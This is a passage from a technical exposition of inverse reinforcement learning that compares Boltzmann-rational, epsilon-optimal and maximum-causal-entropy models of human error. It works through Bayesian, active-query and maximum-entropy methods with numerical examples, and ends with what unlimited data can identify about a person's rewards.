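R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q*(s′, a′)

In the commute, the train with a change has an action value of −34. The situations it can lead to are worth −15 with probability 0.8 and −35 with probability 0.2, or −19 on average. The reward for the first step is therefore −34 − (−19) = −15, the fifteen minutes to the junction. This takes one subtraction, whereas finding the action values from the rewards requires planning the whole trip. The program evaluates the prior at the derived rewards, correcting for the change of variables, and computes the likelihood from the action values.

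Because the calculation is now simple, ValueWalk can compute the slope of the posterior quickly. It uses this slope in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that follows the slope to make long moves that still land on probable points. An epsilon-optimal version would save just as much planning, since the best action is obvious from a list of action values. But the slope of its likelihood would be zero, so Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would lose most of its benefit.

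Sampling is still slow when states are numerous or continuous. Variational inference replaces it with optimisation, adjusting a distribution from a convenient family, such as the Gaussians, until it resembles the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar applied this to Bayesian IRL in 2021 with AVRIL, which trains one neural network to estimate rewards and another to estimate action values. *X-KD* (2026), which adapts AVRIL to language models, explains its objective as the sum of three terms. The first makes the observed choices probable under a Boltzmann policy, and the second keeps the estimated rewards close to the prior. Neither of these connects the two networks, so the third pushes the action values to agree with the rewards.

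AVRIL is fast, but it keeps only a single estimate of the action values, so it understates uncertainty about the rewards. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried AVRIL for choosing which demonstrations to request, found its uncertainty estimates unreliable, and went back to PolicyWalk and ValueWalk.

The newest of these methods is QVIRL, from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026). It combines the two ideas by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the action values, including the correlations between them, and then deriving the distribution of the rewards from it. This requires two approximations. The largest of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian that has approximately the same mean and variance. The Boltzmann probability averaged over uncertain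 action values has no exact formula, so QVIRL approximates it by shrinking each difference in value according to how uncertain that difference is. If A is better than B by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, this uncertainty lowers the probability of choosing A over B from 73 to about 66 per cent.

Tests on 100 small random grids compared QVIRL with AVRIL, using ValueWalk's samples as the reference. QVIRL's 90 per cent credible intervals contained the true reward in 90 per cent of cases, and AVRIL's in 52 per cent. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100, policies based on the posterior mean reward scored 75 for ValueWalk, 71 for QVIRL and −22 for AVRIL. QVIRL also learned the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders from raw pixels, with scores close to those of IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no posterior over rewards. These results are good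 evidence that QVIRL approximates the Boltzmann posterior well, but they don't test whether that posterior would be right about a person, because the simulated experts in the grids and the Atari games were Boltzmann-rational.

The averaging in QVIRL would also help with the epsilon-optimal model. If the observer is unsure whether A or B is worth more, the probability that A is best rises gradually with A's estimated advantage, so the likelihood changes smoothly instead of jumping. Flat likelihoods are a serious problem for methods that evaluate one reward function at a time, but not for every gradient-based method.

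Another approach is to estimate the likelihood from data. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the observer has records of other experts whose reward functions are known, for example clinicians who wrote down the aims of a treatment. It estimates how probable a choice is under a candidate reward function from what experts with similar reward functions did in similar states. This requires neither Q* nor a formula for errors, but it does require those records, and it assumes that the experts in them chose optimally. Mandyam and colleagues describe their proof that the posterior concentrates on the right answer as the first for Bayesian IRL, although Melo and Lopes had proved something similar ten years earlier for a finite list of candidates.

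### Generalized binary search with the epsilon-optimal model

Melo and Lopes use the epsilon-optimal model to decide which questions to ask an expert. Their algorithm, GBS-IRL, is a version of generalized binary search, which selects each question to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. Like Ramachandran and Amir, they chose their noise model for convenience.

They write γ for the probability of a best action and β for the probability of each other action, so with one best action and m others, γ is 1 − ε and β is ε/m. In the variant that allows ties, β is ε itself. The algorithm works as follows:

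1. Draw a finite list of candidate reward functions from the prior, and solve the decision problem for each.
2. Replace each candidate with a record of which actions are best in each state. If two candidates have the same record, merge them and add their probabilities.
3. Group together the states on which no candidate distinguishes one from another, so that the program needs to consider only one state from each group.
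4. In each group, find the action that is most likely to be best according to the current probabilities. The score of the group is twice that likelihood minus one, so a score of 1 means that all candidates agree.
5. Ask about a state in the group with the lowest score. There is one exception. If two groups both score above the minimum, predict different actions, and differ in their best actions for only a single candidate, ask about one of these two at random.
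6. Multiply the probability of every candidate that agrees with the expert's answer by 1 − ε, and that of every other candidate by ε/m. Rescale so that they add up to one, and return to step 4.

When the questions run out, the program reports the most probable candidate. Steps 1 and 2 use the plateaus. Only the actions that a reward function makes best matter, so the program can discard everything else about the function before asking any questions. The program also does all its planning in advance, although a Boltzmann observer with a finite list of candidates could do that too.

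An epsilon-optimal observer can ask questions to learn what it cannot learn by watching. After the twenty choices, R1 and R2 are equally probable, and another choice from the same menu would not separate them. Suppose the machine can also offer a menu on which A has sold out. R1 predicts B there and R2 predicts C, so this menu scores nearly 0, while the full menu scores nearly 1. GBS-IRL picks the menu with the lower score, so it asks her to choose between B and C. If ε is 0.3 here too, each B adds log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 nats, in favour of R1. Five more Bs than Cs would give odds of about 70 to 1 for R1. A Boltzmann observer with β = 1 would gain 9 nats from every B, but it had less need to ask.

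Melo and Lopes prove an upper limit on the probability that the program's best guess is still wrong after t questions:

P(wrong) ≤ N × (1 − λ)ᵗ

N is the number of distinct candidates and λ is the rate of progress. The rate depends on how well the available questions divide the candidates, and it can't exceed a quarter of the following quantity:

g = p × (1 − q̂/p̂) − q × (p̂/q̂ − 1)

Here p is the true probability of a best action, q is the true probability of another action, and p̂ and q̂ are the values the program assumes for them. The first part is the progress from correct answers, and the second is the damage from errors.

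The theorem requires the program to overestimate the error rate. If the assumed values are exactly right, g is zero and the limit never falls, and if they are too optimistic, g is negative. If the true error rate is 0.1, the best value to assume by this formula is 0.25, which gives g = 0.4 and makes each answer count for half as many nats as it should. With 500 candidates, the theorem then guarantees a 95 per cent chance of the right answer after 93 questions, provided that the questions divide the candidates well. The program learns more slowly this way, but a few unlucky errors do not make the true candidate seem very improbable.

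This guarantee covers a favourable case, in which a chain of groups connects any two states and only one candidate changes its best actions at each link. Melo and Lopes point out that this condition fails if the candidates include every possible policy. The machine would then have to ask about every state, and choosing its questions carefully would hardly reduce their number. Ties between best actions can also make the limit meaningless, so Melo and Lopes add a version that looks for at least one best action in each state.

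In practice the algorithm needed far fewer questions. Melo and Lopes ran 200 trials on each problem, with 100 questions per trial and a list of 500 candidates that always included the true reward function. They give the probability of an error as 0.1. This must be the total across all the other actions, because a best action has probability 0.9 and there are at least three others, so giving each of them 0.1 would make the sum exceed one. The program knew the noise model exactly, so g was zero in these experiments, and the theorem gives no guarantee in that case.

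The program identified the correct candidate after only about ten questions on a simulated driving task with 16,875 states, and after about twenty in a 900-state maze with trap rooms. The maze was probably harder because its only reward is at the goal and the other candidates had similarly sparse rewards, so many of them recommended the same actions. Ten questions is a plausible number for the driving task because, without errors, nine well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find one candidate among 500.

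Two other methods for choosing questions did about as well as GBS-IRL on small problems. One calculates the expected information gain of each possible question, and it took many times longer to run. The other picks the states where the candidates disagree most. It did worse than GBS-IRL on medium-sized problems, especially those with many actions, but matched it on large ones. The experiments used the epsilon-optimal model to simulate the expert's errors for all three methods, so they compare ways of choosing questions and do not test the model itself.

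Melo and Lopes also let the expert report how much reward a state gives. Such reports could directly distinguish R1 from R2, which her choices among A, B and C cannot do under the epsilon-optimal model. Melo and Lopes found that choices are generally more informative than reports, unless a few reports reveal most of the reward function.

A human expert who answers a machine's questions knows that she is teaching, and this may change what she does. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked people to move to one of three goals on a grid. Some only had to reach the goal, while others also had to show a partner where it was. Over three trials, the second group took the route that better revealed their goal 1.8 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for the first. The Boltzmann-rational and epsilon-optimal models both assign equal probability to equally short routes,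 so neither predicts this preference. In a second experiment, a standard IRL algorithm learned more from people who were showing than from people who were only doing the task.

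## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning derives a noise model from averages in the person's behaviour, whereas Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assumes a noise model and uses it to find which reward functions make the observed choices probable. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed the maximum-entropy method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to learn how taxi drivers choose their routes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a later version as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

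### Matching feature counts

The observer begins with a list of features that might matter to the person. For a driver these could be miles of motorway and the number of left turns. Adding up each feature along a whole path, from start to destination, gives the path's feature counts f₁, f₂ and so on. The method assumes that the reward of a path is a weighted sum of its counts:

reward(path) = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …

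To learn the weights θ, the observer averages each count over the paths the person took, then looks for a probability distribution over paths with the same averages. Abbeel and Ng proposed this kind of matching in 2004 because it guarantees equal performance. If a driver's routes average five miles of motorway and three left turns, any other mix of routes with those averages is also worth 5θ₁ + 3θ₂ to her, whatever the weights are.

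Many distributions have the right averages, and Abbeel and Ng had no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. The derivation is the one for a single choice, applied to whole paths, and it gives

P(path) = exp(reward(path)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the exponentials over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra point of reward makes a path 2.7 times as probable. The formula needs no separate β, because the scale of the weights does the same job. To compare it with the other models, one can still write the numerator as exp(β × total reward).

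To find the weights, the observer starts with a guess and improves it step by step. The slope of the log-likelihood for each weight is

average count observed − average count the model expects

If drivers make fewer left turns than the current weights predict, the weight on left turns goes down. The search stops when every expected count equals the observed count. These weights also make the observed paths most probable. When each action has only one possible outcome, the log-likelihood has no local peaks where the search could get stuck, whereas the Boltzmann likelihood based on Q* can have them.

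A road network has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts in two passes. The backward pass starts at the destination and finds, for each state, the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from that state to the destination. The probability of each action is the share of this sum that comes from paths beginning with that action. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state.

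### Whole routes and single turns

Ziebart and colleagues use three equally good routes between two points to show how the maximum-entropy model differs from the Boltzmann-rational model. Two of the routes begin on the same road and split later. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the driver first chooses between two equally good roads, so the route that starts on its own road has a probability of 50 per cent and the other two have 25 per cent each. The maximum-entropy model assigns each route a probability of one third.

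The Boltzmann-rational model can even make the slowest route the most probable. Suppose the lone route takes 12 minutes, the other two take 10 minutes each, and β is 0.1 per minute. The Boltzmann-rational model then gives the lone route a probability of 45 per cent and each faster route 27.5 per cent. The maximum-entropy model gives the lone route 29 per cent and each faster route 35.5 per cent.

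However, the maximum-entropy model has the duplicates problem elsewhere. If the two routes that share a road differ only in which side of a small park they pass, and all three routes take equally long, the model predicts that two thirds of drivers will set off towards the park. Half would be more plausible, and the Boltzmann-rational model predicts this. Which model does better depends on whether drivers think of the two routes as distinct.

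The maximum-entropy model predicted taxi drivers' routes better than the Boltzmann-rational model. Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 drivers in Pittsburgh for twelve weeks, covering over 100,000 miles, on a map with more than 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of sharp turns. On 7,403 test trips, the maximum-entropy model's most probable route shared an average of 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route. The average was 77.3 per cent for the Boltzmann-rational model and 72.4 per cent for a model in which drivers take the fastest route. The maximum-entropy and Boltzmann-rational models differed more in the probability they gave the actual routes, which was nearly three times as high under the maximum-entropy model (comparing geometric means).

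The comparison was between two models with graded errors, and it provides little evidence about bad mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues had discarded about 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, and these could easily have included trips by drivers who got lost. They also restricted the maximum-entropy model to reasonably good routes to save computing time.

### Counting errors and adding up their costs

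When outcomes are certain and rewards are undiscounted, the gaps in value between the best actions and those taken along a path add up to the reward the path loses compared with the best path. The maximum-entropy probability of a path therefore falls exponentially with the total reward lost to errors, regardless of how many errors there are. In the epsilon-optimal model, the probability depends only on the number of errors.

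Consider two drivers who make the same number of choices, each among three actions. One makes five errors that cost 0.1 minutes each, such as picking the slower lane. The other misses an exit once and loses 5 minutes. With ε = 0.1, an error has probability 0.05 and the best action 0.9, so every additional error makes a path 18 times less probable. The first driver makes four more errors than the second, so the missed exit is 18⁴, or about 100,000, times as probable as the five slow lanes. With β = 1 per minute, the maximum-entropy model compares a total cost of 0.5 with one of 5, and the five slow lanes are exp(4.5), or about 90, times as probable as the missed exit. (These are odds between two particular paths, not between all paths with five errors and all paths with one.)

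The method therefore produces graded errors because it matches quantities that add up to reward, not because it assumes that people make them. Matching the average number of errors instead would give the epsilon-optimal model, as it does for a single choice.

### Fitting a person whose errors ignore cost

Suppose the person choosing among A, B and C is in fact epsilon-optimal, with ε = 0.3. The observer uses a single feature, the value of the chosen action under R1, which is 10, 9 or 0. The person's average for this feature is 8.35.

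With a weight of 1 on this feature, the model's expected average is 9.73. The slope is 8.35 − 9.73 = −1.38, so the observer lowers the weight until the two averages are equal, at about 0.13.

| | A | B | C | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her true rates | 70% | 15% | 15% | 8.35 |
| Maximum-entropy fit | 47% | 41% | 12% | 8.35 |

The fit is poor because the Cs account for 1.5 of the 1.65 points she loses on average. The model can fit that many Cs only if value hardly affects her choices, so it also predicts that she chooses B almost as often as A. Its predicted error rate is 53 per cent, while her actual rate is 30 per cent.

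In *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) fit a Boltzmann model with Q* by maximum likelihood, and point out that this matches the person's choices in each state instead of her feature counts. With only one choice and one feature, their method would give the same 47, 41 and 12 per cent, so the fault does not come from matching averages as such.

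Whether the error in the noise model matters depends on how the fitted model is used. A machine that imitated the fitted model would collect 8.35 on average, the same as she does, so the performance guarantee still holds. The weight is also positive, so a machine that maximised the learned reward would correctly pick A. But the fitted model would predict her next choice badly, and someone who read the weight as a measure of how much she cares would conclude that she cares very little.

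Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, prove that maximum-entropy predictions have the smallest worst-case log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happens. In the example, the fit has a log loss of 0.98 nats per choice for anyone whose average is 8.35. Predicting 70, 15 and 15 per cent would reduce the loss to 0.82 for this woman, but raise it to 1.90 for someone with the same average who took B 93 per cent of the time and C the rest. An observer who knows only the average has good reason to want this guarantee, but it is not evidence that people err in proportion to anything, and an observer with the full record of her choices knows much more than the average.

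That observer could use a separate feature for each action. The fit would then reproduce 70, 15 and 15 per cent exactly, with B and C worth the same and A worth 1.54 more. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) restates a result that any policy which gives every action some probability is the exact maximum-entropy policy for some reward function, if the rewards may change over time. So with enough freedom in the rewards, a bad noise model makes the inferred reward function wrong without making the fit any worse.

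### When outcomes are uncertain

The path formula works for road maps, where each turn leads to a known road. When actions have uncertain outcomes, the path also depends on chance. For this case, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied exp(reward) by the probability of the chance outcomes along the path. They offered this as an approximation that assumes chance has only a limited effect on behaviour.

Gleave and Toyer use an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis to show what the approximation predicts when chance has a large effect. An agent can take a sure route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100. If both routes are equally long and rewards are undiscounted, the sure route has weight exp(1). The shortcut has weight 0.5 × exp(1) + 0.5 × exp(−100), which is almost exactly half as much, equivalent to a penalty of only log 2,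 or 0.69 points. The approximation therefore predicts that a third of people take the shortcut, even though its average reward is −49.5 and the sure route's is 1. If the reward for the sure route is one point lower, the predicted share rises to 58 per cent.

The remedy is to maximise only the entropy that comes from the person's choices. A path's total entropy also includes entropy from chance events, so a method that maximises the total favours actions with unpredictable results. In the commute, the woman catches the connection four times in five, and this uncertainty adds 0.5 nats of entropy to the train with a change. At β = 0.1 per minute, that would make the train look five minutes better, although she can't control whether she catches the connection. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this "bonus entropy".

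The 2010 paper by Ziebart and colleagues removes it by maximising the causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of each action given what the person knows when she takes it:

H = average of −Σ log P(aₜ | sₜ)

"Causal" means that an action may depend on past and present states but not on future ones. If outcomes are certain, the causal method is identical to the one from 2008, according to *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Researchers still build on the causal version, for example by extending it to very large populations of interacting agents in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026).

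The older flaw persists in guided cost learning and adversarial IRL, two methods that use neural networks for tasks such as controlling simulated robots and don't need a known model of the environment. Gleave and Toyer explain that guided cost learning is well founded only in deterministic environments, and that many of the main theoretical results for adversarial IRL also require determinism.

### Soft action values

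Maximising causal entropy while matching feature counts leads to a policy that looks like the Boltzmann-rational model but has different action values. If rewards are scaled so that β = 1, the formulas are

P(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = log Σ exp(Q_soft(s, b))

The last sum runs over the actions b available in s. The observer computes these values backwards from the end, as in ordinary planning. The calculation differs from that of Q* only in using the logarithm of a sum of exponentials instead of the maximum over the next actions.

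Suppose the choice among A, B and C comes at the end of a longer task. Under Q*, the state where she makes it is worth 10, because Q* is calculated as if she will always take A. With β = 1 she sometimes takes B, so her expected reward is only 9.73. The soft value is log(exp(10) + exp(9) + exp(0)), or about 10.31, which is more than the value of the best action. Gleave and Toyer's derivation shows that this is because a soft value is the expected reward under the person's own noisy policy plus the entropy of her choices, which here is 9.73 + 0.58.

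Soft action values differ from Q* in that they subtract the value lost through later errors and add a bonus for randomness. The bonus is always at least as large as the loss, because the logarithm of the sum can't be smaller than the logarithm of its largest term. Taken literally, the formula describes someone who prefers a future with many good options to one with a single, slightly better option. Skalse and Abate therefore analyse maximum causal entropy and Boltzmann rationality as separate models, including in their theorems on robustness.

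The two models coincide for a single choice with no later consequences. They also agree when every action leads to equally valuable futures by either measure. Otherwise, an observer who confuses them may wrongly infer that the reward function includes a preference for keeping options open, or miss such a preference when the reward function does include it.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested their method in a helicopter simulator. They added noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller to produce five flights of 100 steps, then learned a cost function from them. A controller optimised for this cost function did better than the noisy flights under the true costs. A rival method, maximum margin planning, did poorly because it looks for a cost function that makes the demonstrations optimal, and none existed. The test supports using a noise model in general, but it measured how well the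 learned controller flew, which is a weaker requirement than recovering what the demonstrator wanted.

### The economists' version

Economists derived the same formulas without treating choices as mistakes. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the Gumbel disturbances behind the Boltzmann formula are real shocks to each option's payoff, which the person sees but the observer does not. If these shocks have mean zero and the right spread, and the person accounts for future shocks when choosing, her choice probabilities exactly match those of the causal-entropy model.

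The soft value of 10.31 also makes sense in these models. When she chooses among A, B and C, she takes B only on days when its shock makes it better than A. Being able to respond to the shocks is worth 0.31 points to her on average, so the state is worth more than 10.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that maximum causal entropy IRL and three standard procedures economists use to estimate rewards all solve optimization problems with the same form of objective, gradient of that objective, and policy. The procedures differ in how they approximate the soft values, which makes some faster than others.

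Because of this equivalence, an observer cannot tell from choice data alone whether the woman who took B made a mistake or had a reason. But a machine that acts for her should always take A if her choices of B are mistakes, and should ask what she noticed today if they are responses to shocks.

### Whether people foresee their own errors

Q* assumes that the person will make no errors after the present one, but she may know that she will. Suppose a woman can walk to a mountain hut along the edge of a cliff in 10 minutes or by an inland path in 20. Each path has five places where she might misstep. A misstep does no harm inland, but at the edge it means a fall, which is as bad for her as 200 extra minutes. She missteps at 2 per cent of these places, regardless of the stakes.

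Q* for the edge path is −10, and it would still be −10 if the cliff were ten times as high. But her chance of falling along the edge is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent, so the path is worth about −10 − 0.096 × 200 = −29.2 to her. If she knows that she slips, she takes the inland path every day.

A learner that assumes Q* sees the walker waste ten minutes a day. A long run of errors is improbable under any noise model with a moderate error rate, so the learner looks for a reward function that makes the inland path best. In the simplest one, she dislikes the edge itself enough to walk more than ten extra minutes to avoid it. If someone then puts up a handrail, the learner will predict that she stays on the inland path, when she would actually switch to the edge path and save the ten minutes. A surefooted robot sent to fetch something from the hut would also take the inland path, to respect a dislike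 that she doesn't have.

The mistake is serious here because her error rate does not fall as the harm from an error grows. With graded errors and β = 0.1 per minute, her chance of stepping over the edge at any one place would be about exp(−20), or two in a billion, and she could safely ignore it. A Boltzmann-rational person choosing between two actions loses at most 0.28/β on average, which is 2.8 minutes in this case, no matter how deep the cliff is. Under the self-consistent variant described by Cundy and Filan, which accounts for later errors, she would therefore still walk along the edge. Anticipating later errors matters much more when the error rate is constant, because the expected loss then grows in proportion to the depth of the cliff.

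The causal-entropy model does predict that she walks inland, but because there are more ways to walk that path; the depth of the cliff has almost no effect. At each of five places inland she can safely step in either of two spots, which gives 2⁵ = 32 ways to walk the path, while there is effectively only one way to walk along the edge. The extra entropy is log 32, or 3.47 nats, which at β = 0.1 is equivalent to saving 34.7 minutes. This outweighs the ten minutes she loses by going inland, so the model predicts that she does so 92 per cent of the time. If the observer had described the inland path as a single action, "walk on", the extra entropy would vanish and the model would predict that she takes the edge path 73 per cent of the time.

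An epsilon-optimal model with foresight would explain her walk correctly. It would replace Q* with the value of each action given that she will keep slipping at rate ε, and assume that she tries to take the action with the highest value. The error rate would then determine which action is best as well as how often she fails to take it. Unlike a model based on Q*, this one also has to account for the fact that people can be wrong about their own reliability. A careless walker who thinks she never slips takes the edge path, while a careful one who lacks confidence goes inland. The observer therefore needs separate assumptions about how often she slips and how often she thinks she does.

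## What unlimited data can reveal under each model

More data would settle many of the questions that twenty choices leave open, but not all, because different reward functions can produce exactly the same choice probabilities. Suppose the observer knows every choice probability in every state exactly, along with the discount factor and the chances of each outcome. Anything the observer could deduce about the reward function from this knowledge is identifiable. According to Skalse and Abate, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the behaviour give the same answer to the question the observer cares about.

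### From choice probabilities to value gaps

In the Boltzmann-rational model, the odds between two actions depend only on β and the difference in their values. Taking logarithms gives

log P(a | s) − log P(b | s) = β × (Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b))

Suppose β is known to be 1 and the person chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 73.1, 26.9 and 0.0033 per cent. From the logarithms of the probability ratios, we can infer that B is worth about 1 point less than A, and C about 10 points less than A. These are the value gaps under R1, but the data don't determine the values themselves.

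In a longer task, the observer learns every gap in every state but not V(s), the value of the best action in state s. Any choice of V(s) for each state leads back to a set of rewards:

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) − gap(s, a)

Each choice of state values V(s) gives exactly one reward function that fits the probabilities perfectly, and no other reward functions fit. A task with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 rewards to infer. The data fix 80 gaps, four in each state, and leave 20 numbers free, one value for each state. Shehab and colleagues quote a corresponding formula for the maximum-entropy model, in which V(s) is the soft value and the logarithm of the choice probability replaces the negative of the gap.

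### Potential shaping and redistribution

Changing the free numbers V(s) is called potential shaping. Two reward functions differ by potential shaping if there is a function Φ, which gives each state a number, such that

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path, the bonus for entering a state cancels the penalty for leaving it. Only −Φ for the starting state remains, and it is the same for every action there, so the gaps between the actions' values do not change.

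For example, a woman lives either in a city or on the coast, and each year she decides whether to stay or move. Moving always succeeds, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Under reward function L, she gets 1 point for each year she begins on the coast. Under reward function M, she gets nothing for staying in either place, gains 9 points for moving to the coast, and loses 9 for moving away. Potential shaping with Φ = 10 for the coast and Φ = 0 for the city turns L into M.

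| Choice | Reward, L | Reward, M | Q*, L | Q*, M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the city, stay | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| In the city, move | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| On the coast, stay | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| On the coast, move | 1 | −9 | 9.1 | −0.9 |

In both places, the worse choice has a gap of 0.9 under L and under M. With β = 1, she makes the better choice 71 per cent of the time under both, so we can't tell from her choices whether she likes the coast or likes arriving there.

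Another change, redistribution over next states, is possible because R(s, a, s′) can depend on where an action leads. It changes these rewards while keeping the expected reward of every action the same. If half of the woman's attempts to move to the coast failed, 9 points for each arrival would be worth the same on average as 4.5 points for each attempt. Outcomes that never happen do not affect the average, so their rewards can be anything. Since her moves always succeed, an observer can't distinguish 9 points for arriving from 9 points for trying.

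The formula for R(s, a) shows that when β is known, the Boltzmann-rational model leaves only these two kinds of ambiguity. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The Boltzmann observer therefore learns how any two policies compare, including policies the person would hardly ever follow.

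### A list of best actions and an error rate

If an observer who uses the epsilon-optimal model assumes that the person does better than chance, the more probable actions in each state are the best ones. Probabilities of 70, 15 and 15 per cent then mean that A is best and ε is 0.3. Without this assumption, the same figures would also fit someone for whom B and C tie for best and who errs 70 per cent of the time. (The Boltzmann observer similarly has to assume that β is positive.)

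Under the epsilon-optimal model, the reward function affects the choice probabilities only by determining which actions are best. An observer could also learn which actions are best from a person who never erred, provided she sometimes took each of them. An epsilon-optimal person's errors therefore reveal ε but add nothing about what she wants.

In the formula for R(s, a), the gap must be zero for a best action but can now be any positive number for the other actions. Skalse and Abate call a change that follows this rule an "optimality-preserving transformation". They prove that two reward functions have the same optimal policies exactly when such a transformation turns one into the other.

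This result extends to the epsilon-optimal model by a direct inference from the model's definition, not by a theorem of theirs. They do prove a lemma that if an observer can compute one thing from another, the first leaves at least as much open about the reward function as the second. An observer can compute the epsilon-optimal probabilities from ε and the list of best actions, so the probabilities can't separate reward functions that share a list. The observer can also read the list off the probabilities, unless ε makes every action equally likely, as ε = 2/3 does with three actions and one best.

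### The scale of the rewards

We have so far assumed that the Boltzmann observer knows β, which is unrealistic. Doubling every reward has the same effect on choices as doubling β, so R1 (rewards of 10, 9 and 0) with β = 1 gives the same probabilities as rewards of 20, 18 and 0 with β = 0.5. If β is unknown, even unlimited data can't show whether a woman cares a lot but chooses carelessly or cares little and chooses carefully.

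Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use this in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* when they consider a demonstrator whose β differs from the one they assumed. She behaves exactly like someone with the assumed β and proportionally larger or smaller rewards.

If β is unknown, the observer still learns that C's gap is ten times B's. This is enough to advise one person, because her ranking of policies does not depend on the scale of her rewards, but not to compare two people. If both choose tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time and only one cup of tea is left, their choices do not show who would miss it more.

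A known reward difference can fix the scale. In the commute, suppose each minute lowers the woman's reward by 1 point by definition. The odds of her taking the direct train rather than walking, which is 50 minutes slower, then give β. If the odds are 148 to 1, their natural logarithm is about 5, so β is about 0.1 per minute. The odds between the two trains then give her penalty for changing, in minutes. This is all a route planner needs, though it doesn't show how much a minute matters to her compared with anyone else. The method also assumes that β is the same in every state. If she is more careful in some states than in others, the observer can compare gaps within a state but not between states.

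The error rate ε avoids this problem because it is a proportion of choices, independent of the scale of the rewards. Each state also gives a separate measurement of ε, so the observer can check whether the rate is constant. But ε is easy to measure only because the model assumes that the size of the stakes does not affect behaviour.

### Removing an option

If A sells out, the epsilon-optimal observer can't determine whether to choose B or C, even with unlimited data from the full menu, but the Boltzmann observer can choose B without knowing β.

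In a longer task, removing an option can also change which earlier choice is best. Suppose the buses in the commute are on strike. The woman who cares only about minutes would normally take the train with a change, and take the bus if she missed her connection. Now she would have to wait at the junction instead. A Boltzmann observer who has watched her on ordinary days knows that the direct train is 6 points worse than the train with a change, and that waiting is 10 points worse than the bus. She misses the connection one time in five, so the strike makes the train with a change 2 points worse on average, but it is still 4 points better than the direct train. The epsilon-optimal observer knows only that she prefers the train with a change to the direct one and the bus to waiting. This observer can't rule out that the gap for waiting is more than five times the gap for the direct train, in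 which case the direct train would now be better.

Removing options deletes some policies from the ranking without reordering the others. The Boltzmann observer knows the whole ranking, so it can always find the best remaining policy. The epsilon-optimal observer knows only which policies are at the top, so if all of those are removed, it can't tell which remaining policy is best.

An observer using the epsilon-optimal model could still learn about value gaps by watching the person choose from other menus. Choices between B and C alone, which GBS-IRL would query, show which is better, and gambles can show by how much. Suppose she can have B for certain, or a ticket that gives her A with probability p and C otherwise. Under R1, B is worth 9 and the ticket is worth 10p, so the ticket becomes the best action once p exceeds 0.9. An observer who finds this switch knows that B lies nine tenths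 of the way from C to A in value. Varied menus can therefore replace graded errors as a source of information about value gaps, but someone has to present those menus to the person.

### Where the learned rewards still work

Skalse and Abate find that the ambiguity causes no problems under perfect choice, Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy, as long as the observer uses the reward function in the environment where it was learned. In a new environment, none of the three guarantees good behaviour. The epsilon-optimal model has the same limit, since it reveals the same best actions as perfect choice.

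Even in a familiar environment, this finding depends on people discounting later rewards by a constant factor. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) consider other kinds of discounting, including hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). They cite extensive research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

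In Skalse and Abate's example of hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, a person values a reward at half its size when it is one step away and a third when it is two steps away. Joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits that follow are worth 30. Before she joins, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once she is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. Skalse and Abate adapt the Boltzmann-rational model to people who discount this way and show that an observer generally can't learn enough from their behaviour to identify the correct optimal policy.

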